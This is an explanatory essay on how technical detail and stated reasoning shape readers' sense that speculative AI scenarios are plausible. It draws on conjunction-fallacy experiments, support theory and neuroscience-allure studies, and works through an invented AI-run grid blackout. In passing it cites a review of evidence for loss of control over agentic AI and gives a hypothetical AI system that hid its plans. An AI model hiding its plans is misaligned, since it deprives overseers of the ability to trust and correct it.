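# How technical detail affects readers' judgement of plausibility in speculative AI scenarios

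## What do technical detail, reasoning and plausibility mean?

A speculative AI scenario is a connected account of how events involving advanced artificial intelligence might unfold. Some writers present these accounts as fiction and others as forecasts, but both often include model names, chip counts, graphs, dates and footnotes. Scenario writing is older than its use for AI. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, two American futurists of the 1960s, defined a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events constructed to draw attention to causes and points of decision. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), a paper on generating scenarios by computer, still uses that definition and retells the best-known case, that of the oil company Shell. In the early 1970s, Shell's planners wrote a set of scenarios, including one in which producer states restricted the oil supply and one in which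 growth continued without a crisis. When the 1973 embargo came, Shell's leaders had already worked through a scenario of disruption.

A speculative AI scenario needs details, because readers can hardly picture a future without them. But each detail is also one more thing that has to come true. Drawing on a series of psychological experiments, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) argued in the essay *Conjunction Fallacy* that extra detail can make an event seem more plausible even as it makes the event less probable. The drop in probability follows from arithmetic, but the claim about how people judge plausibility needs evidence.

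### One blackout in three versions

Suppose that someone writes this about a country's electricity grid:

> By 2032 AI systems run the country's electricity grid. A fault that they share causes a blackout that lasts a week.

A second writer tells the same story with more particulars:

> By 2032 AI systems run the country's electricity grid. The largest of them, Corvane-4, uses 48,000 chips and responds to a change in demand within 30 milliseconds. In February a fault that the systems share causes a week-long blackout.

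A third writer leaves those particulars out and offers reasons:

> By 2032 AI systems run the country's electricity grid. The operators handed over control because solar panels and car chargers had made supply and demand swing faster than a control room could follow. They all bought from one supplier because the regulator had approved only one and none of them wanted to wait years for a second. The backup controllers use the same supplier's software, so when a fault stops the main systems, it stops the backups too. Few engineers remain who can restart a grid by hand, and the blackout lasts a week.

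All three are invented, and Corvane-4 does not exist. The second and third depart from the first about equally in one respect, since both add claims that the first does not make.

### Technical detail

Technical detail is specific content that draws on technical knowledge or imitates it. The definition includes imitation because many readers cannot tell the two apart. For example, a reader who knows little about data centres cannot tell whether 48,000 chips is a sensible or an absurd number for running part of a power grid.

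Such detail takes several forms, which readers can use in different ways. A mechanism explains how one thing causes another, such as the backups failing because they share software with the systems they back up. A reader can look for gaps in it without consulting anything else. A quantity gives a size, which a reader can check against comparable sizes they already know. Jargon is the vocabulary of a trade, such as "black start", which grid engineers use for restarting a grid without power from outside. Other engineers will know exactly what the phrase means, but most people can only take it as a sign that the writer knows the trade or wants to appear to. A graph usually shows a series of quantities, and in a forecast the line often continues past the last measurement, where it becomes guesswork. A citation refers the reader to another work, and it supports the claim only if that work contains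 what the writer takes from it.

A detail of any form can be essential or incidental. It is essential if the scenario's outcome depends on it, and incidental if the writer could change or remove it without changing the outcome. Renaming Corvane-4 or halving its chips would leave the blackout unchanged, but giving the backup controllers different software might shorten the week without power to an hour. Whether a detail is essential also depends on which outcome is in question. The response time is incidental in the second writer's story, but it would become essential if she went on to argue that no human could have stepped in quickly enough. February would become essential if she counted deaths from cold.

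A detail is supported if the writer offers evidence for it or a reader could find some, and unsupported otherwise. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Burdensome Details*, recommends asking of every detail in a scenario, "How do we know this detail?" His example is a futurist's scenario of a war fought with nanotechnology, in which China rejects an international control agreement and an arms race follows. He asks how anyone knows that it will be China. If a writer has good evidence for one claim in a scenario, readers may also trust the other claims because they are part of the same story.

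The two distinctions cut across each other, as the blackout shows.

| | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| **Essential** | The backups share the main systems' software, and the writer cites purchase plans that the operators have published. | The backups share the main systems' software, and the writer offers no grounds for thinking so. |
| **Incidental** | The largest system uses 48,000 chips, and the writer cites its maker's specification. | The largest system uses 48,000 chips, and the writer made the number up. |

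Real cases are less tidy than the table, since support comes in degrees and a supported detail can still be false. But the table makes it easier to see where a scenario can go wrong. An essential detail without support is a weakness because the outcome fails if the detail is false. An incidental detail with support is harmless in itself, but a writer who cites a source for every chip count and none for the decisive step may look more careful than she has been. Invented incidental details are ordinary in fiction. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) call them "artistic verisimilitude", a phrase that Pooh-Bah, a character in Gilbert and Sullivan's comic opera *The Mikado*, uses to defend embellishing a story.

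The same psychologists describe a lawyer who adds guesses about a defendant's motive or method. They observe that the guesses make the case more coherent but can only lower its probability. Motive matters in a murder case, so essential details can cause the same problem as incidental ones like model names and months.

### Reasoning and the conjunction rule

Reasoning, in a scenario, is the evidence and inferences a writer offers for thinking that one step would lead to the next. It overlaps with technical detail. The shared software in the third blackout is a technical detail because it is a mechanism, and it is also reasoning because it connects one step to another by explaining why the backups fail. Reasoning doesn't need technical language. The third version contains no jargon and no number apart from the year. Reasoning can also be weak. The third writer asserts that the regulator approved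 only one supplier but offers nothing to show that a regulator would.

Probability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely an event is. For a one-off event such as the blackout, two people with different knowledge can reasonably settle on different numbers, and probability theory does not pick out the correct one. It does restrict how one person's numbers may relate to each other. The simplest restriction is the conjunction rule:

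P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

The probability that two events both happen can never be higher than the probability of either one alone. Suppose a town's weather record covers 1,000 days, of which 200 had rain and 50 had both rain and thunder. A day picked at random from the record has a 0.2 probability of rain and a 0.05 probability of both rain and thunder. The second probability cannot exceed the first in any town's record, because every day with rain and thunder is also a day with rain. The rule holds whether or not the two events influence each other.

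How much a detail costs depends on how strongly the rest of the story already implies it:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

In the weather record, a quarter of the rainy days had thunder, so the probability of rain with thunder is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. If the added detail were a cloudy sky instead, the second factor would be close to 1 and the probability would barely fall. Yudkowsky's moral is therefore slightly too strong, since adding a detail that is certain to accompany the event does not lower the probability at all. But a forecaster who names the month of an event, with no reason to prefer one month to another, divides the probability by twelve. Small reductions also add up. If a writer adds five claims to a story and each is 90% probable given everything before it, the full story is about 0.59 times as probable as the original. With ten such claims, the figure is about 0.35.

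The rule applies when one person judges two statements using the same knowledge. It doesn't limit what that person may learn from reading. Someone who had never considered that backups might share software with the main systems may read the third version and then raise her estimate for the first, bare one. This is consistent as long as she still rates the third version, with all its claims, as no more probable than the first.

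### Vivid, possible, likely

Plausibility is harder to define than probability because different fields use the word for different things. Here it means a reader's sense that something could well happen, which is not a probability. Abdelwahed and colleagues use a slightly weaker definition, in which a scenario is plausible if it can happen and need not be likely. They also treat all the scenarios in a set as equally plausible. Scenario planners have long argued over how plausibility and probability relate. In *Plausibility and Probability in Scenario Planning*, Ramírez and Selin (2014) trace the confusions through the history of both terms and object to the habit of making planners choose between them.

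Most of the definitions that Glette-Iversen, Aven and Flage (2022) found for *The concept of plausibility in a risk analysis context* treat plausibility as a way of expressing uncertainty. Their own definition combines likelihood with a judgement of how good the supporting knowledge is. In AI safety, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) judge plausibility by the evidence alone in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They grade 19 studies for quality and direction, and call the risk that developers lose control of an AI system "weakly plausible". They mean that the supporting evidence has serious limitations, and state explicitly that they do not mean the risk is unlikely. Someone who reads the phrase in a headline will probably think they do. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) takes its general definition from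 the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, which defines a plausible hypothesis as one that people have some reason to believe before anyone tests it.

In research on readers, the practical danger is confusing one reaction with another. A reader who reacts warmly to the second blackout may be reporting that she can picture it, that she thinks it could happen, or that she expects it. She may picture the dark streets in February very clearly and still be sure that the engineers would restore power by the evening. Or she may accept that such a fault could happen and put the odds at one in a thousand. *Perceived Realism* (Cho, Shen and Wilson, 2014) gives some empirical support for separating such reactions. In its study of responses to persuasive stories on three topics, the sense of realism had several dimensions, among them plausibility, typicality, consistency and perceptual quality (roughly,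 how convincingly the story is shown). Plausibility predicted how emotionally involved people became, but not whether they identified with the characters.

People can also judge how representative a description is separately from how common it is, if the question makes the distinction clear. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of Stanford students whether a weight of 124 to 125 pounds or a weight above 135 pounds was more representative of a female student there, and 68% chose the narrow range, which is near the middle of the distribution. When they asked a different group which description fitted more women, 78% chose the wider range.

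Readers may not take the word "probable" on a questionnaire to mean mathematical probability. In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) asked 18 students in Munich to rank statements about a fictitious woman by probability, then to explain the word to an imagined participant who was not a native speaker of German. The students produced 39 paraphrases, of which only 7 were mathematical, and the most common was "possibility". Given a list of 13 meanings, they most often ticked "possibility", "conceivability", "plausibility" and "reasonableness". The sample is tiny, and the German word, *wahrscheinlich*, goes back to a Latin one for "similar to the truth", so the proportions may not carry over to English. The students also weren't reading about the future. Even so, the result casts doubt on treating readers' answers about how probable a scenario is as numbers between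 0 and 1.

Even when readers are asked directly how plausible a scenario is, their answers can be ambiguous. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) builds on ratings in which lay readers scored short stories about harms from AI from 1 ("not plausible") to 5 ("extremely plausible"). A reader who gives a 4 might mean that the harm could easily happen or that she expects it to. Barnett and colleagues use the score mainly to discard stories rated below 3. The ambiguity may not matter for that purpose, but it would for a forecast. Three separate questions would be clearer: how well can you picture this, could it happen, and out of 100 futures that start from today, in how many does it happen?

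Tversky and Kahneman similarly accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they warn against using them as the main tool for estimating probabilities.

### What each addition is worth to a reader

The model name, the chip count, the response time and the month give a reader of the second blackout story a more definite picture. They may also give her the impression, which could be correct, that the writer knows about such systems. But the story gives her no reason to expect a blackout, with or without these details.

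The third version explains what a doubtful reader of the first would question: why operators would hand over control, why they would all depend on one supplier, and why the backups would not save them. The writer has not supported these explanations, and a smooth chain of unsupported reasons may persuade the reader just as a chip count might. Each reason is also another claim that must be true for events to happen exactly as told, so the full story is less probable than its outcome alone. But the reader can argue with the reasons. An engineer who knows that her regulator insists on backups from a second maker can point to the sentence she rejects and say how the outcome would change. If she corrected the number of chips in the second version, she might trust the writer less, but the case for a blackout would be no weaker.

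## Does added detail make a scenario seem more likely?

Most of the evidence that detail can make an unlikely story convincing comes from experiments that Tversky and Kahneman began in 1974, with more than 3,000 people and dozens of problems. In a typical problem, one description contained everything in another and added something, so by the conjunction rule the longer description could not be more probable. Sometimes each person compared both descriptions, and sometimes separate groups judged one each. Some objections apply to only one of these designs.

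### Linda

The best-known problem describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman wrote the description to suggest an active feminist and not a bank teller. They asked 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second option was chosen by 85% of the students, but it cannot be more probable than the first, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

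The psychologists then tried to make the rule obvious. They changed the shorter statement to say that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% of 75 students still rated the feminist bank teller as likelier. They showed 58 others an argument for each answer, and 65% preferred the argument that Linda resembles a feminist more than a bank teller. When they asked 60 students which statement they would bet on for an imaginary $10, the share choosing the feminist bank teller fell to 56%.

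Training in statistics helped only when the comparison was obvious. Of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% committed the fallacy when they rated the two statements directly. But when the same statements appeared in a list of eight, 85% of 32 doctoral students in decision science ranked "feminist bank teller" as more likely than "bank teller", about the same share as among students with no training in statistics.

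Extra words alone did not produce the effect. When Tversky and Kahneman dropped the sketch and described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone judged her less likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

### Forecasts with a cause attached

Speculative scenarios have more in common with the forecasts that Tversky and Kahneman tested in 1982. They asked 245 undergraduates and 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul how likely certain events were in the following year. Most of those at the congress were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Each question had two versions, one with the outcome alone and one that added a possible cause, and each person saw only one of them. Participants answered on a nine-step scale from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

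| Participants | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood somewhere in North America drowns more than 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people: 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The United States and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations completely: 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland, and the two powers suspend relations completely: 0.47% |
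| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and US consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |

The percentages are geometric means, which are less sensitive to a few very high answers than ordinary averages are. All three differences were statistically significant.

The diplomatic forecasts are the furthest apart, by a factor of about 3.4, and the inconsistency is larger than that figure suggests because relations could also break down without an invasion. If the forecasters thought that half of all breakdowns would follow an invasion of Poland, then their 0.47% for both events together implies 0.94% for a breakdown of any kind, nearly seven times what their colleagues estimated.

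Each forecaster saw only one version, so none contradicted herself. The two averages cannot both be right, but the experiment does not show which is wrong. The forecasters who read about Poland may have guessed too high, or the others may have guessed too low because Poland did not occur to them.

Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the gap was smaller for oil because a large fall in consumption already makes people think of high prices. A related experiment with 171 students supports the idea that adding a cause has more effect when readers would not have thought of it themselves. The students read about John P., a meek businessman with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked four possible findings of a police investigation by likelihood. In one group, 23% ranked "he killed an employee" above "he was a drug addict". The other group's list added that he killed the employee to stop him talking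 to the police, and 50% ranked this above drug addiction. From this and similar problems, Tversky and Kahneman concluded that a motive tends to make an action seem more likely if the motive explains the action, seems fairly likely in itself and does not come to mind unprompted. A scenario writer would look for causes with these qualities.

### Why a better story can look like a better bet

Suppose Linda's description fits 1,000 women, of whom 20 are bank tellers, and 15 of those 20 are active feminists. The probability that Linda is a bank teller is then 2%, and the probability that she is a feminist bank teller is 1.5%. Someone who judges by resemblance pictures the kind of person described and compares each statement with that picture. "Bank teller" matches it badly, but "feminist bank teller" matches better because the feminist part fits. If they report the match as a probability, or let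 it raise their estimate, they will judge the longer statement more probable.

Tversky and Kahneman checked this by asking 88 students how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each group. In 85% of the rankings, feminist came first, feminist bank teller second and bank teller last. Those answers are reasonable, because adding a feature that fits Linda does increase the resemblance. But when other participants ranked the statements by probability, the average ranks were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.98.

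The invasion of Poland makes a breakdown in relations seem more likely by supplying a cause for it. Suppose a forecaster gives an invasion a 1% chance, and a 40% chance that relations would break down if it happened. The probability of both events is 0.01 × 0.4, or 0.4%. However, people more naturally ask what an invasion would lead to than how probable the whole sequence is, so the 40% comes to mind first. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that this higher figure acts as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little, so the forecaster might end up at 1%. A colleague who sees only the breakdown has no such anchor, and she may say 0.1% if she can't think of a reason for a breakdown.

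Tversky and Kahneman used another pair of problems to isolate the effect of a link between details. They asked 115 students whether it was more probable that a Mr F. had had a heart attack or that he had had one and was over 55, and 58% chose the second. In the other problem, the man over 55 was an unrelated Mr G. The separate facts were as probable as before, but Mr G.'s age could not help explain Mr F.'s heart attack, and the error rate fell to 29% among 90 students.

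In all these problems, the detail that affects people's judgement either fits a description or helps to explain an outcome. Corvane-4's chip count, in the second version of the blackout story, does neither. The experiments therefore apply more directly to the third version, with its single supplier and shared software, than to the second.

### Did participants misread the question?

Participants may have taken "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist, in which case choosing the longer statement breaks no rule of probability. Later researchers ruled out this reading by adding "a bank teller and not a feminist" as a separate answer. According to the review *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?*, fewer people then committed the fallacy, but it remained common. The review reports a similar result for the word "and", which can mean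 more in conversation than it does in logic. In one experiment, researchers offered bets and reminded participants that both events had to happen to win, and the fallacy persisted. Neither misreading can easily explain the Polish forecasts. As Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy*, forecasters asked only about the suspension of diplomatic relations had no reason to read it as "suspension but no invasion".

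The word "probable" is a more serious problem. Hertwig and Gigerenzer found that students in Munich mostly took it to mean something like "possible" or "conceivable", and they argue that this was an intelligent reading of an odd question. People expect a speaker to mention only what is relevant. If the question is about mathematical probability, Linda's life story is irrelevant, because the conjunction rule alone determines the answer. So participants look for a meaning of "probable" that makes the story relevant. Of the 15 Munich students who broke the rule, 12 had offered no mathematical paraphrase of the word.

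If this explanation is right, participants should break the rule less often when they first judge how typical Linda is. Having already used the life story, they no longer need to find a use for it. They also have reason to think that "probable" means something else, because they wouldn't expect to be asked the same question twice. Hertwig and Gigerenzer tested this on 90 students in Salzburg. Among those who judged only probability, 88% broke the rule, against 59% of those who judged typicality first. Among students who thought aloud, the figures were 82% and 27%. The groups had only 22 to 24 members each, and Hertwig and Gigerenzer could not explain why thinking aloud made the difference larger. Still, the wording clearly accounts for a good part of the Linda result.

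Asking for numbers of people had an even larger effect. When Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked 20 students how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers, and how many were feminist bank tellers, nobody broke the rule. Tversky and Kahneman had found a similar effect with a problem about heart attacks, in which 65% of students erred when they estimated percentages of men, 25% when they estimated how many out of 100, and 11% when they first estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. Tversky and Kahneman think this happens because counting helps people see that one group lies inside the other, while Hertwig and Gigerenzer think it happens because "how many" can only be read mathematically. Other researchers' results vary, and one experiment that Hertwig and Gigerenzer cite found violation rates of 85% with probabilities and 81% with frequencies.

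One of Tversky and Kahneman's results is hard to explain by wording, because it came from a bet that did not depend on the meaning of "probable" or "and". They described a die with four green faces and two red ones, to be rolled 20 times, and offered $25 to anyone whose chosen sequence turned up. One option was red-green-red-red-red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the front, which can only appear if the shorter one does too. Of 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence. It has a larger share of green, so it looks more like what a mostly green die would produce. Few of the students interviewed afterwards had noticed that one sequence contained the other.

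### Money and discussion

The students who were given the Linda problem worked alone and received no reward for a correct answer. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, tested whether these conditions affected the results. They gave the plain two-statement version to 361 students in California, who answered alone or after discussing it in groups of two or three. Some received $2 for filling in the form. Others were told that there was a correct answer and that it would earn them $4.

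| | Error rate with flat payment | Error rate with $4 for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 58% | 33% |
| In pairs | 48% | 13% |
| In threes | 26% | 10% |

Even the students who worked alone for a flat payment had an error rate well below the original 85%. Discussion helped, though less than it would have if everyone who saw the answer had convinced the rest of their group. If 58% of individuals err and groups are formed at random, all three members of a group should miss the answer about 20% of the time (0.58 × 0.58 × 0.58), but groups of three erred 26% of the time.

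Charness and colleagues concluded that the fallacy matters little for economics, because people usually consult others before important decisions and have something to gain from getting them right. Their experiment does not fully support this conclusion, because all the participants saw both statements and could notice the inconsistency, and the $4 group knew that a correct answer existed. The forecasters in Istanbul saw only one version. A group discussing a published scenario usually sees only one version too, and nobody gives its members a shorter one to compare or tells them that the comparison has a correct answer.

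### Surprise and evidential support

Some critics accept that people prefer the longer statement but dispute that this is a mistake. *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* (Maguire, Moser and colleagues, 2018) argues that people in everyday life judge how likely something is by how much it would surprise them, that is, by how far it would force them to revise their beliefs. Four heads in a row may make someone suspect the coin. Adding two tails makes the sequence look more ordinary, although it also makes it less probable. Similarly, learning that Linda works in a bank might suggest that she has changed since her student days, and learning that she is also a feminist makes the news less surprising.

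Maguire and colleagues tested the idea on 191 computer science students. Some read about Linda as a person. Others read that programmers had filtered a social media database and by chance got a single record, with Linda's name, age and degree. This second wording was meant to present Linda as the output of a random process about which there was nothing more to learn. In the first group, 64% chose the longer statement, compared with 39% in the second. The rewording changed several things at once, so surprise may not have caused the drop.

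Tversky and Kahneman had already considered surprise, and argued that it would be absurd to bet on the less surprising of two outcomes when it is also less probable. Maguire and colleagues answer that people avoid betting when the other side may know more than they do. That is a fair point about the Linda problem, but it doesn't apply to the die, because the students knew its faces and did bet on it. Surprise is also the wrong measure for someone who wants to know whether a scenario will happen.

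A better explanation builds on the idea of evidential support. Evidence supports a claim if it makes the claim more probable than it was before:

P(claim given evidence) > P(claim)

A claim can be very probable without being supported by a particular piece of evidence. The review *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* describes experiments from 2013 in which Tentori and colleagues separated the effects of probability and support. They told participants that a person, O., had a degree in violin performance, and asked which was most probable: that O. was an expert mountaineer, an expert mountaineer who gave music lessons, or an expert mountaineer who owned an umbrella. Most participants thought O. was more likely to own an umbrella than to give music lessons, since nearly everyone owns one, but the violin degree supports only the music lessons. Of the answers that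 broke the conjunction rule, 83% were the music lessons option and 17% were the umbrella option. In a similar problem about a Swiss person, the split was 79% for being able to ski and 21% for having a driving licence.

These results refine the older account based on resemblance. They also count against the theory that people average the probabilities of the parts, because averaging would favour the umbrella. If the same holds for scenarios, adding things that everyone already accepts does little to make a scenario seem more likely. Mentioning that the operators used computers would not make the blackout seem more likely, but mentioning that few engineers could still restart the grid by hand might well do so, if the rest of the story had prepared the reader for it.

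The 85% figure for Linda has proved a poor measure of how often people reason badly. Much of it depends on wording, and small rewards or a short conversation reduce it further. People still commit the fallacy in bets, in numerical estimates and in versions that rule out the main misreadings, and the review concludes that a suitable problem can still produce it in more than half of judgements. The difference between the two groups of forecasters also stands, since none of these critics tested anything like it. That result is the most relevant to scenarios, although the added cause may have given the forecasters useful information.

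### Listing the ways it could happen

A scenario can add detail by joining claims with "and" or by listing alternatives with "or". Replacing "a blackout" with "a blackout caused by a software fault, an attack, a storm or anything else" unpacks the event into alternatives. The two phrases cover the same cases, so the probability should stay the same.

Tversky and his fellow psychologist Derek Koehler argued in *Support Theory* (1994) that it usually does not. In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of one event can receive different numbers. Each description has a degree of support, written *s*, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A as against B is then:

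s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose that, for one reader, "a blackout" has a support of 2 and "no blackout" has a support of 8. She will put the probability of a blackout at 2/10, or 20%. The unpacked version reminds her of causes she had forgotten and makes the others more prominent, so its support might be 3. Her estimate then rises to 3/11, or about 27%. If someone instead unpacks the alternative, by listing the backups and repair crews that could prevent a blackout, support for "no blackout" might rise to 12 and her estimate would fall to 2/14, or about 14%.

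In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) varied how typical the listed cases were. Listing typical cases did not change the judged probability, but listing atypical ones lowered it. They note that support theory in its original form cannot explain this drop. In an earlier experiment by members of the same team, students thought death from "a natural cause" more likely than death from "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause". Asthma and flu are weak examples, and they may have drawn the students' attention away from heart disease and cancer. Similarly, a writer who lists ways AI could cause a disaster may make the disaster seem less likely if those ways are strange.

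Most scenarios describe one path in detail without spelling out the alternatives. Tversky and Kahneman warned that this favours outcomes reached through a series of likely steps over outcomes that could happen in many unlikely ways. A plan with ten steps, each with a 95% chance of success given that the earlier ones worked, fails about 40% of the time. Yet it is easy to describe the plan succeeding, while any particular way it could fail sounds far-fetched.

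### Imagining an event

Merely imagining an outcome can also make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), John Carroll asked people before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined Ford winning did. Koehler reviewed such studies in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and concluded that any task that makes people temporarily treat a claim as true can raise their confidence in it. He suggested that they adopt, for a while, a point of view in which the claim holds, and that this affects how they weigh the evidence and what further evidence they look for.

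If readers think an AI catastrophe is more likely after reading a detailed account of one, a bare sketch might have had the same effect. To find out what the detail adds, a researcher has to compare the effect of the detailed account with that of a plain one.

### From one-sentence forecasts to futurists

In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky applies the experiments to people who write about the future and to their readers. He recalls someone captivated by a theory that universes have evolved to make advanced civilisations manufacture black holes, through which the universes reproduce. Yudkowsky answered that universes are more likely to replicate for any reason at all than to replicate in that particular way. The other person had been treating evidence that universes replicate as evidence for the whole theory.

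Yudkowsky thinks that the forecasters in Istanbul should have cut their estimate by "a factor of four, at least" when they saw the word "and". But the average estimates differ by a factor of 3.4, and that ratio compares the answers of two groups, so it doesn't show how much an added claim should lower an estimate.

Yudkowsky's other suggestion is sounder. It concerns a 1981 experiment in which 68% of participants thought it more likely that President Reagan would support unwed mothers and cut funds for local governments than that he would support unwed mothers. Yudkowsky recommends measuring the absurdity of each claim in bits, where one bit stands for a probability of 1/2, two bits for 1/4 and so on. If support for unwed mothers scores four bits and the cuts score one, the total is five, a probability of 1/32. People who average the scores will think that the sensible claim makes up for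 the absurd one. Adding the scores works as long as the second is calculated assuming the first claim is true. For example, if Reagan would have supported unwed mothers only in exchange for the cuts, the cuts would add no bits.

Yudkowsky also advises the forecasters to think of other reasons why relations might break down. This is unpacking, and it could correct their mistake by raising their estimate for the breakdown alone.

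The conjunction rule applies to AI scenarios just as it does to the Linda problem, but the psychological findings are harder to transfer. The forecast about Poland adds one claim to one outcome, whereas a long AI scenario may add hundreds. Each further detail might make the scenario seem more likely, have little further effect, or make it seem less likely if it doesn't fit with the rest. Tversky and Kahneman found a small example of such a reversal. Participants judged the statement that a man named Bill was bored by music and played jazz for a hobby to be less probable than either part.

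The forecasters also gave their estimates after reading a single sentence with no author, argument or sources. A person who spends an hour with a scenario can question its reasoning, look up its claims and consider the author's record. She may also treat the details as examples of what could happen and judge only the general course of events. Average estimates in the experiments were below 4%, which left room for a threefold rise that would be impossible for a reader who already gives an outcome a 50% chance.

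Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to provoke errors and cautioned that the results do not show how common such errors are elsewhere. They also tested motives, causes and personal traits, so their results are weak evidence about the effect of a chip count or a footnote. The three blackout stories could be used for a first test of such details. Separate groups would each read one version and estimate in how many of 100 futures a week-long blackout happens by 2032. If the second group's estimates were higher than the first group's, incidental details alone would have raised them.

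## Does technical language persuade apart from the reasoning?

The experiments on Linda and the invasion of Poland added traits and causes, but other psychologists have tested technical language itself. They take an explanation or claim, add technical material that contributes nothing to it, and compare readers' ratings with and without the addition. Most have used brain science, but some have used an equation, a bar chart, a chemical formula or medical vocabulary.

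### Irrelevant brain science

Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008), in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, gave people short accounts of psychological findings, each followed by an explanation. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching their point of view and so project their own knowledge onto others. The bad explanation was that people make more mistakes judging what others know than judging what they know themselves, which only restates the finding. Some versions added that brain scans link the curse to circuits in the frontal lobe. Knowing where in the brain something happens does not explain why it happens, so the addition should have made no difference.

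Participants (81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts) rated how satisfying each explanation was, from −3 to 3. All three groups preferred the good explanations. But adding neuroscience raised the ratings that novices and students gave to bad explanations, despite the students' coursework. The experts were not impressed by it and rated good explanations lower when they contained it.

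Adding a sentence to an explanation also makes it longer, and people tend to prefer longer explanations. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, separated the effect of length from that of neuroscience in a study of 322 people and found that each made explanations more satisfying. When another 255 people compared a good explanation directly with a bad one, they usually chose the good one, but less often when only the bad one mentioned neuroscience. According to a summary of this research in *Idea Technology and Ideology*, jargon hardly mattered, because any reference to the brain was enough.

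In *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) repeated the test online with 430 people, from some without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. Irrelevant neuroscience again raised ratings among people with little expertise, while experts rated bad explanations lower when they contained it. Good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, a small gap given that the bad ones explained nothing. Ratings also varied about as much between the 18 findings as between good and bad explanations. An experiment that uses a single AI scenario could likewise end up measuring the peculiarities of that text.

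The same team had collected ratings of the curse of knowledge from 887 biology and biochemistry students between 2008 and 2022. Each student rated one version on a scale from −2 to 2.

| | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Bad explanation | −0.04 | 0.07 |

Adding the brain sentence lowered the good explanation's rating by about half a point and raised the bad one's by a tenth of a point. This suggests that an unnecessary technical sentence can lower readers' ratings of a good explanation. The result does not contradict what Weisberg and her team found among novices, because these students knew some biology and rated only one finding.

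Neuroscience has unusual prestige, and details about computer chips may not have the same appeal. In *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor asked whether the effect is specific to neuroscience. Another study by the same three psychologists, cited by Väth and colleagues, found that people generally prefer explanations that refer to a more basic science, such as a biological explanation that mentions chemistry. A writer on AI could exploit this preference by claiming that a system hid its plans "because of activity in its middle layers", which gives the location of the activity but doesn't explain why the system hid its plans.

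### Liking an explanation and believing it

Bennett and McLaughlin (2023), in *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)*, combined 60 experiments with 13,088 participants and found that adding neuroscience to explanations raised their ratings by an average of 0.25 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). If ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating with neuroscience would fall at about the 60th percentile of the ratings without it. The true average effect may be smaller, because journals seem to have published fewer of the studies that found no effect. Results also varied so much that a new experiment might plausibly find anything from a slight negative effect (−0.22) to a fairly large positive one (0.72).

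Part of the disagreement comes from what the experimenters asked. Bennett and McLaughlin set aside eight outlying results and sorted the rest by outcome. The average effect was 0.28 when participants rated their satisfaction, the quality of an explanation or how well they felt they understood it. It was 0.09 when they said whether they agreed with the claim or found it convincing, which would move the average rating only from the 50th to about the 54th percentile.

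This comparison needs some caution because Bennett and McLaughlin thought of it only after looking at the data. Most of the experiments on agreement also tested pictures of brains, which generally had weaker effects than text. Eleven of the 18 results on agreement come from one classic experiment and its ten replications, which Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, carried out with nearly 2,000 people. Their combined estimate was that a brain image raised agreement by 0.07 points on a four-point scale. Still, the other seven results were just as small.

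In one experiment from the meta-analysis, Rhodes and colleagues (2014) added neuroscience to a description of a flawed study. Readers felt that they understood the study much better (an effect of 0.94) and rated its quality slightly higher, but they found it no more convincing and were no better at spotting the flaw. Similarly, a passage on chip architecture may leave readers of an AI scenario feeling better informed without making them more convinced or better at spotting errors.

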